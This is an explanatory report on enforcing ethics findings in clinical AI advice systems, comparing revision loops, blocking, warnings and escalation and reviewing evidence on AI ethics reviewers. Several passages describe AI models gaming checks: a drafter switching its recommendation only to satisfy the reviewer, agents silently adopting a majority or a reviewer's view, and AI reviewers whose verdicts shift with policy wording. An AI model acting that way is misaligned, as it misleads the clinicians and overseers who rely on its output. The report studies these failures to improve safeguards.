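# Enforcing ethics review findings in clinical decision support systems

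## Ethics findings and the ways to enforce them

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as showing an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Many newer ones use large language models, so a doctor can type a question in ordinary words and get a proposed plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models.

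Advice from a clinical decision support system can be medically sound and still wrong the patient. It may overlook a refusal of treatment, reveal something the patient said in confidence, or recommend less care for some groups than for others. A developer or hospital can add a review step to catch these faults, but catching one changes nothing without enforcement, which is whatever the system does in response to the finding.

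### From the question to the screen

A clinician types a question. The software adds material from the patient's record and passes both to an AI model, which drafts an answer. Before the clinician sees this draft, a reviewer checks it for ethical faults. The reviewer may be a set of written rules, a second AI model or a person. If the draft has no faults, it goes to the screen. If the reviewer finds a fault, the reviewer records an ethics finding, and the system has to act on the draft.

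Leaving clinicians to do the checking, instead of enforcing ethics findings, is risky because of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. Wu and colleagues note that developers already expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. A 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced the bias to limited attention and found it most pronounced under heavy mental load. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw the AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments).

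Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Clinicians also underuse good advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by Wu and colleagues, AI assistance improved performance, but the physicians often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them. All of these results concern diagnosis and treatment. An ethical consideration missing from an answer is probably even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen points to it.

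### What counts as an ethics finding

An ethics finding is a reviewer's recorded judgment that a draft, or a pattern across many drafts, has a stated ethical fault. The usual terms for these faults come from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in a 1979 book (University of Washington, *Principles of Bioethics*). *Principles of Clinical Ethics and Their Application to Practice* (Varkey, 2020) defines the four for working physicians. Beneficence is the obligation to act for the patient's benefit, and non-maleficence is the obligation not to harm. Autonomy is the patient's power to decide about their own care. Informed consent, truth-telling and confidentiality all derive from it, so a draft letter that discloses a diagnosis to an employer without permission violates autonomy. Justice requires fair treatment and a fair distribution of care. Violations of justice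 may show up only across many drafts, when the recommendations for one group are consistently weaker.

Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then someone has to weigh them. In one of Varkey's cases, a 56-year-old lawyer with probable lung cancer understands the plan to operate and refuses it, and Varkey holds that the physician must respect the refusal. In another, a drowsy 20-year-old student with bacterial meningitis refuses antibiotics without giving a reason. Varkey favours treating him, since the illness may have clouded his judgment and delay could kill him. A rule that flagged every draft proposing treatment after a refusal would correctly flag surgery for the lawyer but wrongly flag antibiotics for the student. The BMJ article *Medical ethics* (1994) likewise states that the principles "do not provide ordered rules". A usable finding therefore has to name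 the fault in a particular draft for a particular patient, not just give a label such as "autonomy". How accurately reviewers can do this is a separate question.

A finding of medical error differs from an ethics finding, although the two overlap. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) illustrates the difference with two patients. Linda, 58, had breast surgery because of a mix-up over her biopsy, and never had cancer. Susan, 78, had heart failure and breast cancer, and underwent a mastectomy. She then learned from a friend that hormone therapy was an option, and realised she would have chosen it. Both women had an operation they did not need. The hospital opened an inquiry into Linda's case at once, but nobody recognised Susan's as a mistake. Mulley and colleagues call hers a preference misdiagnosis.

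A reviewer can check a diagnosis against a test result and a dose against a guideline. But to detect Susan's problem it needs to know what Susan wants, and neither the record nor the doctor is a reliable source for that. Mulley and colleagues cite research in which doctors believed that 96% of breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy put living as long as possible among their top priorities, while 59% of the patients themselves did.

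Many faults are both clinical errors and ethical breaches. Recommending a drug that endangers a fetus is bad medicine and violates non-maleficence. Diagnostic software that performs worse on darker skin is inaccurate and unjust. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this as one of six cases. Errors of omission, which cause harm by leaving out something the patient needed, also belong in both categories. Wu and colleagues connect preventing such harm with beneficence. In their tests of AI systems on specialist consultation cases, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

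### The same draft under each response

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker et al., 2026) describes a fictional case that is useful for comparing the options. Two lines of therapy have failed for a 67-year-old patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer, who clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. In the original scenario, the autonomous AI agent managing the case takes this wish into account but gives it less weight than the risks and recommends palliative care. In an alternative ending, the agent gives third-line therapy and the patient dies after severe toxic effects.

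In the version adapted here, the software only advises an oncologist. Its draft recommends palliative care, stating that third-line therapy offers little extra survival and considerable toxicity, and that the patient's general condition is declining. The medical reasoning may be entirely correct, but the draft does not address the recorded wish for aggressive treatment, and the ethics finding concerns that omission.

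In a revision loop, the system sends the draft back to the model with the finding, the reviewer checks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. A good second version would keep the clinical assessment, acknowledge the patient's request, and suggest that the oncologist discuss the goals of treatment with the patient before deciding. Varkey calls that conversation imperative once a cancer has stopped responding. However, the model might satisfy the reviewer by switching its recommendation to chemotherapy, which leads to Bisson and colleagues' alternative ending.

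Withholding, also called suppression or blocking, keeps the draft off the screen. The oncologist sees a fixed deferral message, such as "No recommendation is available for this question", and loses the draft's survival and toxicity assessment along with its fault. If the reviewer relied on an old note and the patient changed their mind last week, the draft had no real fault and the system has made a false block. Withholding can also put patients at risk. In the cases that Wu and colleagues used, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm 37% of the time, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the advice of individual models. This comparison exaggerates the danger of withholding, because an oncologist without the draft still has their own training.

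With a warning, the oncologist can read the draft and sees beside it the finding that the patient has asked for aggressive treatment, which the draft does not discuss. A warning that the oncologist can dismiss alone is a soft stop. A hard stop is a block that nobody can pass, or that needs someone else's approval. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a finding. Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings because too many are unhelpful. Li and colleagues name it among the problems of the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool that American hospitals adopted widely before it had adequate independent validation.

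Logging stores the finding and shows the oncologist the model's draft unchanged. This doesn't help the current patient, but a hundred similar entries might show that the system routinely overlooks patients' wishes. Logging is also useful before release, when a hospital can run the reviewer in shadow mode and record what it would have done without acting on it. Escalation sends the finding to a named person or body with the power to decide on it, such as a senior oncologist or, where its powers extend that far, a hospital ethics committee. The decision has to come before treatment begins.

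### Two published designs

Bisson and colleagues propose an Ethical Reasoning Module that every medical AI agent would consult. The module would review the agent's decisions from an ethical viewpoint and enter into "mutual discussion to minimize ethical tension". It could sit inside the agent, run as separate software or come from an outside vendor. Regulators would have to approve the module, and it would have to keep a structured record of inputs, outputs, reasoning and its exchanges with the agent.

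The module is one of six interventions in a short proposal by Bisson and colleagues. Another is a set of explicit conditions under which a human must step in, with that person's identity recorded. Structured patient preference profiles would combine advance directives, values surveys and optional questionnaires on the patient's ethical stance, and patients could update them as their circumstances change. Hospital ethics committees would get tools and training for reviewing AI decisions. The last two are an open international collection of ethical scenarios for testing agents, and regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited deployments in real clinics under a regulator's supervision. Bisson and colleagues report no trial of the proposal.

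The proposal also doesn't specify how the discussion ends. If the module keeps objecting that the cancer patient's wish deserves an answer, and the agent keeps citing toxicity, there is no limit on the number of rounds and no rule for whose view prevails. Human intervention depends on clinical thresholds, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome, and unresolved disagreement is not a listed trigger. Third-line chemotherapy would plausibly cross such a threshold, but a recommendation to forgo it might not, in which case no human would learn of the dispute before the agent acted.

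Agreement between an AI agent and a reviewer can also be a problem. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of financial auditing, considers an agent that gives way to a reviewer's unsupported opinion, in which case the two checks amount to one. Most of the agents that changed their answer recalculated the figure without citing the reviewer, so the reviewer's opinion was recorded as the agent's own reasoning. The full record that Bisson and colleagues ask for would at least let a later reader see who took the position first.

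Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MDTeamGPT*, built a working system that imitates a hospital's multidisciplinary team. One AI agent picks the specialists for a case, and the specialist agents then discuss it for up to ten rounds. If they cannot agree, the system takes the majority view and breaks ties at random. Another AI agent, the Safety and Ethics Reviewer, is then instructed to look for harmful or unethical suggestions, filter them out, refine the conclusion and output a final answer. In the one worked example, a woman 22 weeks pregnant has a urinary infection. The reviewer rejects ciprofloxacin because it could harm the fetus, and confirms nitrofurantoin. This example shows a check on drug safety and involves no conflict over what the patient wants.

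Chen and colleagues give a rule for resolving disagreements among the specialists, but it does not cover disagreements with the reviewer. They describe no step that returns the case to the specialists, and the reviewer's instructions do not allow it to withhold an answer or call a human, so its answer is final. The reviewer outputs only the chosen option, so in the cancer case the oncologist could receive a rewritten recommendation with no sign that it had been rewritten. It is also unclear how much the reviewer contributes to the system's score of 90.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, because Chen and colleagues did not include it among the components they removed one by one to measure their effect.

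In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 articles, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a system escalate to a human when its agents disagree, when confidence falls below a set level, or when an action crosses a clinical risk boundary. They offer this rule as an illustration and have not tested it. They also warn that clinicians find it hard to challenge a plan from several agents because it looks like a consensus. On that view, a system that settles disputes internally and shows only one answer makes automation bias worse.

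There is little direct evidence on enforcing ethics findings. Of the 58 sources in the systematic review by Li and colleagues, only 12 examined AI agents in the strict sense, and only 4 substantively addressed human oversight. The review's governance framework includes escalation pathways, but the review presents it as a proposal that still needs testing. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents a system that records the evidence behind each proposed order so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject it, but the evaluation was retrospective, and how clinicians would use the record remains unknown.

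Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from clinical safety checks and prescribing alerts, and it applies only partly to ethics findings. A pharmacist can look up whether two drugs interact, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer has taken a dying patient's wish seriously enough. So an enforcement method that works well for drug alerts may produce more false blocks and more overrides when used for ethics findings.

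## Writing findings precise enough to enforce

Every form of enforcement depends on the content of the finding. A revision loop cannot work unless the finding specifies what the model should change, and a clinician who reads a warning needs something to check against the record.

### The parts of a finding

For the cancer draft adapted from Bisson and colleagues, which leaves out the patient's wish for aggressive treatment, a vague finding might read:

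> Autonomy concern. This response may not fully respect the patient's values. Please reconsider.

A model that receives this has to guess what was wrong, and the oncologist cannot check it either. A usable finding for the same draft, with invented details from the record, could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | The draft recommends palliative care and does not mention the patient's request for aggressive treatment. |
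| Passage | Draft, first sentence: "Recommend palliative care." Omitted from the record: oncology note of 3 March, "wants all available treatment". |
| Standard breached | Hospital rule: a recommendation that departs from a recorded treatment preference must state the preference and the reason for departing from it. |
| Severity | High. An oncologist who relies on the draft could end cancer treatment without discussing it with the patient. |
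| Reversibility | Reversible for now, but the patient is declining and may be too weak for third-line therapy within weeks. |
| Confidence | High that the draft omits the request. Moderate that the request is current, because the note is three weeks old. |
| Cure | State the request, explain why the draft departs from it, and suggest discussing the goals of treatment with the patient. The recommendation itself need not change. |

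An omission can't be quoted, so the passage entry has to include whatever the draft left out. This also protects against false blocks, because an oncologist who spoke to the patient yesterday can see at once that the finding relies on an old note. The cure entry keeps the model from switching its recommendation to chemotherapy just to satisfy the reviewer.

Severity and reversibility need separate entries because a less serious harm can be harder to reverse. A letter that reveals a minor diagnosis to an employer may do modest harm, but nobody can take it back once it is sent. A draft that ignores a patient's refusal of surgery is more serious, but the surgeon has time to correct it before the operation.

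The severity levels also need definitions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how chatbots responded to users at possible risk of suicide. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the most common disagreement, 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". If severity determines whether the system blocks a draft, one reviewer's rating would let the answer through and the other's would block it.

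The confidence entry should rest on more than the AI reviewer's own estimate. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to five models. The models' median confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, although they disagreed on 27 of the 59 dilemmas that all five answered. The dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so the study could not test whether the confidence was justified. A hospital could base the entry on how often the reviewer has been right about the same kind of fault, which the hospital can measure in shadow mode.

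### What rules, models and people can detect

A fixed rule compares items that the software can read reliably. For example, it can flag a draft that recommends a blood transfusion when the record contains a coded refusal of blood products. Its result is the same every time, and anyone can see the reason for it. But it misses a refusal that a nurse typed into a free-text note, and it cannot distinguish Varkey's lawyer, who understood the operation he refused, from the drowsy student with meningitis. The structured preference profiles that Bisson and colleagues propose would give rules more data to compare. If a profile lists a wish for aggressive treatment, a rule can at least check whether the draft mentions that wish.

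A second language model can read the notes and recognise a wish in whatever words the patient used. Its main weakness may be leniency towards omissions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection of medical conversations with grading criteria, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good answer would acknowledge the gap or ask a question. Four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The AI graders also tended to favour answers from their own company's model, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different provider than the drafting model. The sample was small, and the model could still answer some of the shortened messages.

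A person can ask the patient, which neither a rule nor a model can do from the record alone. A senior oncologist can find out whether the request of 3 March still stands, and a physician at the bedside can assess whether the student can make the decision. Human review is slower and costs more, and people also disagree. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), five physicians judged 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, and their agreement was 0.77 on the same kind of scale. That is good agreement, but each case had only two possible answers, yes or no.

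### How well models judge medical ethics

Two benchmarks test this at scale. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,648 questions based on the four principles, of which 2,182 are multiple-choice questions from ethics textbooks and 1,466 are open questions based on case commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. For each open question, experts approved a list of points that a good answer should cover, about four on average, and an AI grader gives full, half or no credit for each point. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 77.5 out of 100 overall. Most models scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge of the principles, than on the open cases, which test their application. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

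Those scores measure how well models answer ethical questions, but the grader's accuracy matters more for a review step. Three clinical experts independently graded 480 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.67 (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect). The AI grader's agreement with the experts' average was 0.71. An average of three people is steadier than any one person's grades and so easier to agree with, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the grader is better than an expert. The grader also worked from a list of points written for each case. An AI reviewer in a hospital has no such list for the patient at hand, so it is probably less accurate.

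*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a general standard instead. Ten open-source models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 other ethics questions. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each principle. One criterion for autonomy is whether the answer considers individual preferences, values and objections. Scoring answers against a general standard is closer to what a live reviewer would have to do.

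Yang and colleagues then had three people score 100 of the answers. A single AI grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the average human score. Averaging the panel's scores raised this to 0.76, close to the 0.79 between the people's own scores. So several AI reviewers may be considerably better than one. The graders agreed with each other least on justice.

The two benchmarks differ on where models are weakest. In MedConstBench, answers scored highest on beneficence and lowest on justice. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on beneficence overall, mainly because of the multiple-choice questions. A designer therefore cannot conclude from either benchmark that an AI reviewer is safe to trust on one principle but not another.

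Agreement among AI reviewers can also be misleading. In the study by Mugu and colleagues, three models available at the time agreed with each other almost as well as the physicians did, at 0.73, but their agreement with the physicians' majority view was only 0, 0.14 and 0.32. The models were making the same mistakes, so a vote among them would not have helped. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven cases where all five had answered no, and found that the main justification differed materially in two.

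None of these studies measured agreement between an AI reviewer and trained clinical ethicists, or among ethicists. The human graders were physicians, other clinical experts or annotators of unspecified background. The nearest evidence is a study by Balas and colleagues, cited by Mitsuyama and colleagues, in which six ethicists rated GPT-4's answers to eight complex cases and found its reasoning limited where nuance and context mattered. The ethicists did not compare the model's verdicts with their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI graders across medicine and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially with the task. Good results in grading clinical summaries, for example, are therefore weak evidence of reliability on ethics findings.

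### How the written standard changes the verdict

In MedConstBench, Yang and colleagues also varied the answering model's "constitution", their term for an ethical policy that the model receives with every question. They compared no policy, the American Medical Association's principles, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short safety instruction to "first, do no harm".

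Eight of the ten models got their best overall score on the clinical dilemmas with the WHO text, but it lowered the score of one small model, Llama-3-8B, from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. The safety instruction lowered the autonomy score of eight models on the same dilemmas, in some cases only slightly. A hospital that adds such an instruction to make its software more cautious might therefore get more drafts like the one in the cancer case. Testing does not have to be expensive, since a trial with 30 dilemmas picked the same policy as the full set of 400 about 90% of the time.

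This experiment gave the policy to the models writing the answers, so it does not show how a standard affects a reviewer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested that directly in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, though on the general safety of AI agents rather than on medicine. Four AI reviewers judged records of agents' actions against a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In a hospital, the choice between those phrases could determine how many drafts the system blocks.

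Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same reviewer. Moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front had the largest effect on three of the four reviewers. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on a rerun, but 31% of the verdicts it changed were unjustified reversals on clear-cut cases. Editing a rule for style can therefore change what the system enforces. Each finding should identify the version of the rule that the reviewer applied, and a hospital should rerun its test cases after every edit.

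An AI reviewer may also give too little weight to the standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion in 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Meta's LLaMA. The grader seems to have relied on its general impression of the answer. The same method would work as an acceptance test for an ethics reviewer, by giving it the cancer draft with the rule reversed and checking whether the finding disappears.

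Narrower questions seem to bring AI models' answers closer to clinicians'. In one case used by Mugu and colleagues, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-emergency surgery. Google's Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, because surgery was in the girl's interest. It answered no when asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", because her guardian had to consent. Revising the prompts in ways like this raised the models' agreement with the physicians to between 0.73 and 0.82. However, the researchers revised and tested the prompts on the same 44 cases, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, also narrowed its questions and put them in a fixed sequence. It credits these changes with helping to bring agreement between AI graders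 and clinicians to at least 0.77, the level that clinicians reached with each other.

Precise wording cannot settle every case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a contested term has to choose one interpretation, and that borderline cases remain even under a detailed standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows the effect in 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, all marked by three examiners and 26 models. People and models agreed well where the marking rules prescribed the result. Where the rules did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading.

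If a rule says drafts must "give due weight" to a patient's wishes, an AI reviewer might give verdicts that look consistent but hide a disagreement among the hospital's own clinicians about what the phrase requires. The people writing the rule should either replace such phrases with something a reader can check, such as whether the draft states the patient's wishes, or have a person decide the question.

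### Faults that only a comparison can reveal

Checking the finding in the cancer case requires one draft and one record, but an unfair recommendation may look reasonable until someone compares it with the one another patient would have received.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this with teams of AI agents. The researchers took 120 real emergency cases from a research database and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. In each team, five copies of a model assessed the case separately, then discussed it for two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five models and four ways of organising the discussion. The main measure was triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

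In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black version of the patient as more urgent on average than the White version. The average gap was small, about 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, but across 60 separate runs it never reversed and was zero in only three. Identical cases should get identical ratings, even if more urgent care may seem to benefit Black patients. Wang and colleagues note that unnecessary urgency exposes patients to excess tests and takes limited emergency resources from others.

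The agents reached consensus through discussion, but the gap remained. In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black version a full level more urgent than the White version, while the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two had adopted the majority's rating, and the team's unanimous answer did not show that any agent had initially rated the versions equally.

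Checking one answer at a time cannot catch a difference between the Black and White versions of a case. A finding has to point to a faulty passage, and neither version contains one, since a triage level of 2 or 3 may be defensible for the same patient. When the researchers had two of the models explain their ratings, the team's decision differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, so a reviewer could read them all and find nothing to report.

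General requests for fairness did not work either. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 in any combination. By then the bias was already in the numbers the agents had passed on. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. There is little reason to expect better results from a revision loop that returns a draft with the comment "check for racial bias".

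Running the whole system on both versions of a case and comparing the final decisions does reveal the gap. A hospital can do this with copies of past cases. The evidence for the resulting finding is a set of paired cases and the size of the difference between their decisions. The remedy is a change to the system, because no edit to a single draft would help. One such change is to remove race before the first agent sees the case. In these experiments, this necessarily eliminated the gap because it made the versions identical. In real records, other details may still indicate a patient's race, so the comparison is still needed.

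Wang and colleagues used cases from one source and teams made up of copies of a single model, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. Reading one answer at a time has the same limitation whatever the size of the gap.

### How many flags are correct

Even when a single draft is enough to reveal a fault, most of an accurate reviewer's flags can be wrong if such faults are rare. Calculating how often flags are wrong requires two rates: sensitivity, the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags, and specificity, the share of sound drafts that it does not flag.

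In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 drafts a day and 2% have an ethical fault, which makes 20 faulty drafts and 980 sound ones. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity catches 18 of the 20 faulty drafts. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the sound drafts, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

| Share of drafts with a fault | Specificity | Faulty drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Flags that are correct |
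|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 18 of 20 | 49 | 27% |
| 2% | 99% | 18 of 20 | about 10 | 65% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 18 of 20 | about 2 | 90% |
| 10% | 95% | 90 of 100 | 45 | 67% |

If the system withheld every flagged draft at 95% specificity, it would block nearly three sound answers for each faulty one. At 99%, about a third of the blocks would still be false. Getting nine out of ten blocks right would take a specificity of about 99.8%. More errors are acceptable in warnings than in blocks because the clinician still gets the answer, although someone has to spend time reading each flag.

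Based on the last row of the table, an easier improvement may be to run a check only where the fault is likely. If the reviewer looked for ignored refusals only in drafts for patients who had refused something, a larger share of those drafts might be faulty, and the same reviewer would be right more often.

Another option is to block a draft only when a second reviewer also flags it. If the second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, then at 95% specificity both would flag about 16 faulty drafts and 2 or 3 sound ones, so 87% of blocks would be correct. However, the system would miss 4 faulty drafts a day instead of 2. The reviewers' errors also may well not be independent. The models that Mugu and colleagues tested agreed with each other far more than with physicians, and two reviewers like that would often flag the same sound draft.

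The agreement figures from the benchmarks do not measure sensitivity or specificity, so a hospital has to measure both on its own drafts. A specificity of 99.8% allows only 2 false flags in 1,000 sound drafts. For contested ethical questions, this may be impossible even to demonstrate, because clinicians whose agreement is 0.67 or 0.77 would probably disagree about many more drafts than that. Automatic blocking is easier to justify for faults that a reader can verify directly, such as recommending a transfusion when the record contains a current, valid refusal of blood.

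## Requiring the system to revise its draft

A false flag does less damage if the system revises the draft instead of blocking it, because the clinician still gets an answer. The hypothetical reviewer that flags 49 sound drafts a day would cause 49 unnecessary rewrites rather than leave that many questions unanswered. A rewrite takes time and can make a good answer worse, but revision is still easier to justify than blocking when a finding is uncertain.

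### The steps of the loop

1. The reviewer checks the draft and records a finding.
2. The system turns the finding into an instruction that states the fault, what the new version must contain and what must stay the same.
3. A model writes a new version.
4. The reviewer checks the new version for the original fault and for any new ones.
5. If a fault remains, the system repeats steps 2 to 4, up to a fixed limit.
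6. At the limit, the system falls back on another response, such as withholding the draft, showing it with a warning or passing it to a person.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) presents a design of this kind for chatbots that advise patients. One AI agent screens the patient's question for missing context, such as age or pregnancy. Two more agents then score the answer, one for clinical risk and the other for invented or unsupported claims. If either score exceeds a set threshold, the system refines the answer repeatedly or blocks it, according to *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*. That paper also reports that the system gave fewer unsafe answers and more usable ones than baseline models such as GPT-4o-mini. Neither score covers confidentiality or a refusal of treatment, so a hospital would have to add a check for ethical faults.

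The instruction in step 2 can only work if the model can act on it. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) sent five models specific repair instructions when their answers broke safety rules. The share of successful repairs ranged from below 10% to 96% depending on the model. The least successful model often produced malformed output, which left the repair step with nothing to revise.

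### The cancer draft in two rounds

The draft in the pancreatic cancer case gives three reasons for palliative care (survival, toxicity and the patient's declining condition) but omits the request of 3 March. The system could turn that finding into the following instruction:

> State that on 3 March the patient asked for all available treatment. Explain why the draft recommends something else. Suggest that the oncologist discuss the goals of treatment with the patient. Keep the recommendation and all three reasons for it.

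Suppose the model returns this version:

> With full respect for the patient's values, I recommend palliative care in view of the declining general condition.

The reviewer finds two faults. The new phrase about values doesn't tell the oncologist what the patient asked for, and the reasons about survival and toxicity have disappeared. The second instruction has to name both faults. The system should also send the original draft again, because the failed version no longer contains the missing reasons. The second round produces this:

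> On 3 March the patient asked for all available treatment. I still recommend palliative care, because third-line therapy offers little extra survival and causes considerable toxicity, and the patient's general condition is declining. Before deciding, please check whether the request still stands and discuss the goals of treatment with the patient.

This version passes, and the oncologist sees it. Passing means that the person who has to decide can see both the request and the reasons for departing from it. It does not prove that palliative care is the right choice.

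The second round could also have gone wrong in a way that is harder to catch. If the model had recommended third-line chemotherapy "in line with the patient's request", a reviewer checking only that the draft mentioned the request would have passed it. A case in the NOHARM benchmark by Wu and colleagues shows how this can happen. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended another infusion with precautions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the stronger answer, recommending that the next dose be held and that her oncologist and an allergy specialist be involved. A revision that changes the recommended treatment therefore needs a clinical check as well as an ethical one.

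### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a revision loop on a narrower rule. In July 2025 it presented guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of its medical chatbot that interviews patients by text and leaves diagnosis and treatment to a physician. The chatbot must not give patients "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that person (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

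The model that conducts the interview is instructed not to give individual advice. But a worried patient may press for an answer, and a model tuned to be helpful may supply one. A separate guardrail agent therefore screens every message before the patient sees it. If the agent detects individual advice, it revises the message, making at most three attempts so that the patient does not wait too long. Its prompt defines advice in detail and includes many examples. The developers refined the prompt on older conversations that medical students had labelled.

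The rule keeps advice from the patient until an overseeing physician has reviewed it. After the interview, another part of the system writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that, under British guidance, physician associates are expected to diagnose or manage independently, and the other half did not. Patient actors played each scenario three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The actors were told to raise concerns and ask questions, including about the diagnosis. Independent physicians then rated the transcripts.

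| Who conducted the interview | Consultations without individual advice | Consultations that definitely contained advice |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% | 15% |

Advice got past the guardrail in 6 of 60 consultations, usually in a single message, although the raters considered none of the six a definite violation. In one borderline example, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. With only 60 consultations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%.

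The trial compared g-AMIE with clinicians, not with the same system without its guardrail agent, so the 90% reflects the original instruction and the revision loop together. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training in text consultations or in following this unusual rule. Only one physician judged each consultation for compliance. When three raters labelled 1,309 messages from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

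A rule against individual advice is relatively easy to write, and the developers had many labelled examples of violations. A hospital's reviewer will probably miss more faults when judging whether a draft takes a patient's wishes seriously.

### Who reviews and who rewrites

In the simplest loop, one model writes, criticises and revises the draft. Wu and colleagues compared this with mixed teams of models on NOHARM, a benchmark of questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and the penalty rises with the severity of the potential harm.

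The researchers tested three arrangements of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a serial chain, a second model revised the first one's answer. In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and another combined their answers. Every later model received the full input and output of the earlier ones.

The gains from adding models depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than a single model. With the same final model and team size, reviewing another model's work beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, so each can catch some of the other's. But the choice of final model mattered more than the mix of models. If a hospital drafts with a strong model and revises with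 a small, cheap one, the revision may therefore add cost and make the answers worse.

These tests measured medical quality, and the second model rewrote the answer itself instead of returning it with a finding. The guardrail agent in g-AMIE and the Safety and Ethics Reviewer in MDTeamGPT also rewrite drafts themselves. This saves a step and avoids miscommunication between the two models, but a reviewer that rewrites a draft and then approves it is checking its own work. If the drafting model makes the change, the reviewer can check it more independently. If the reviewer does rewrite the draft, another model can do the final check.

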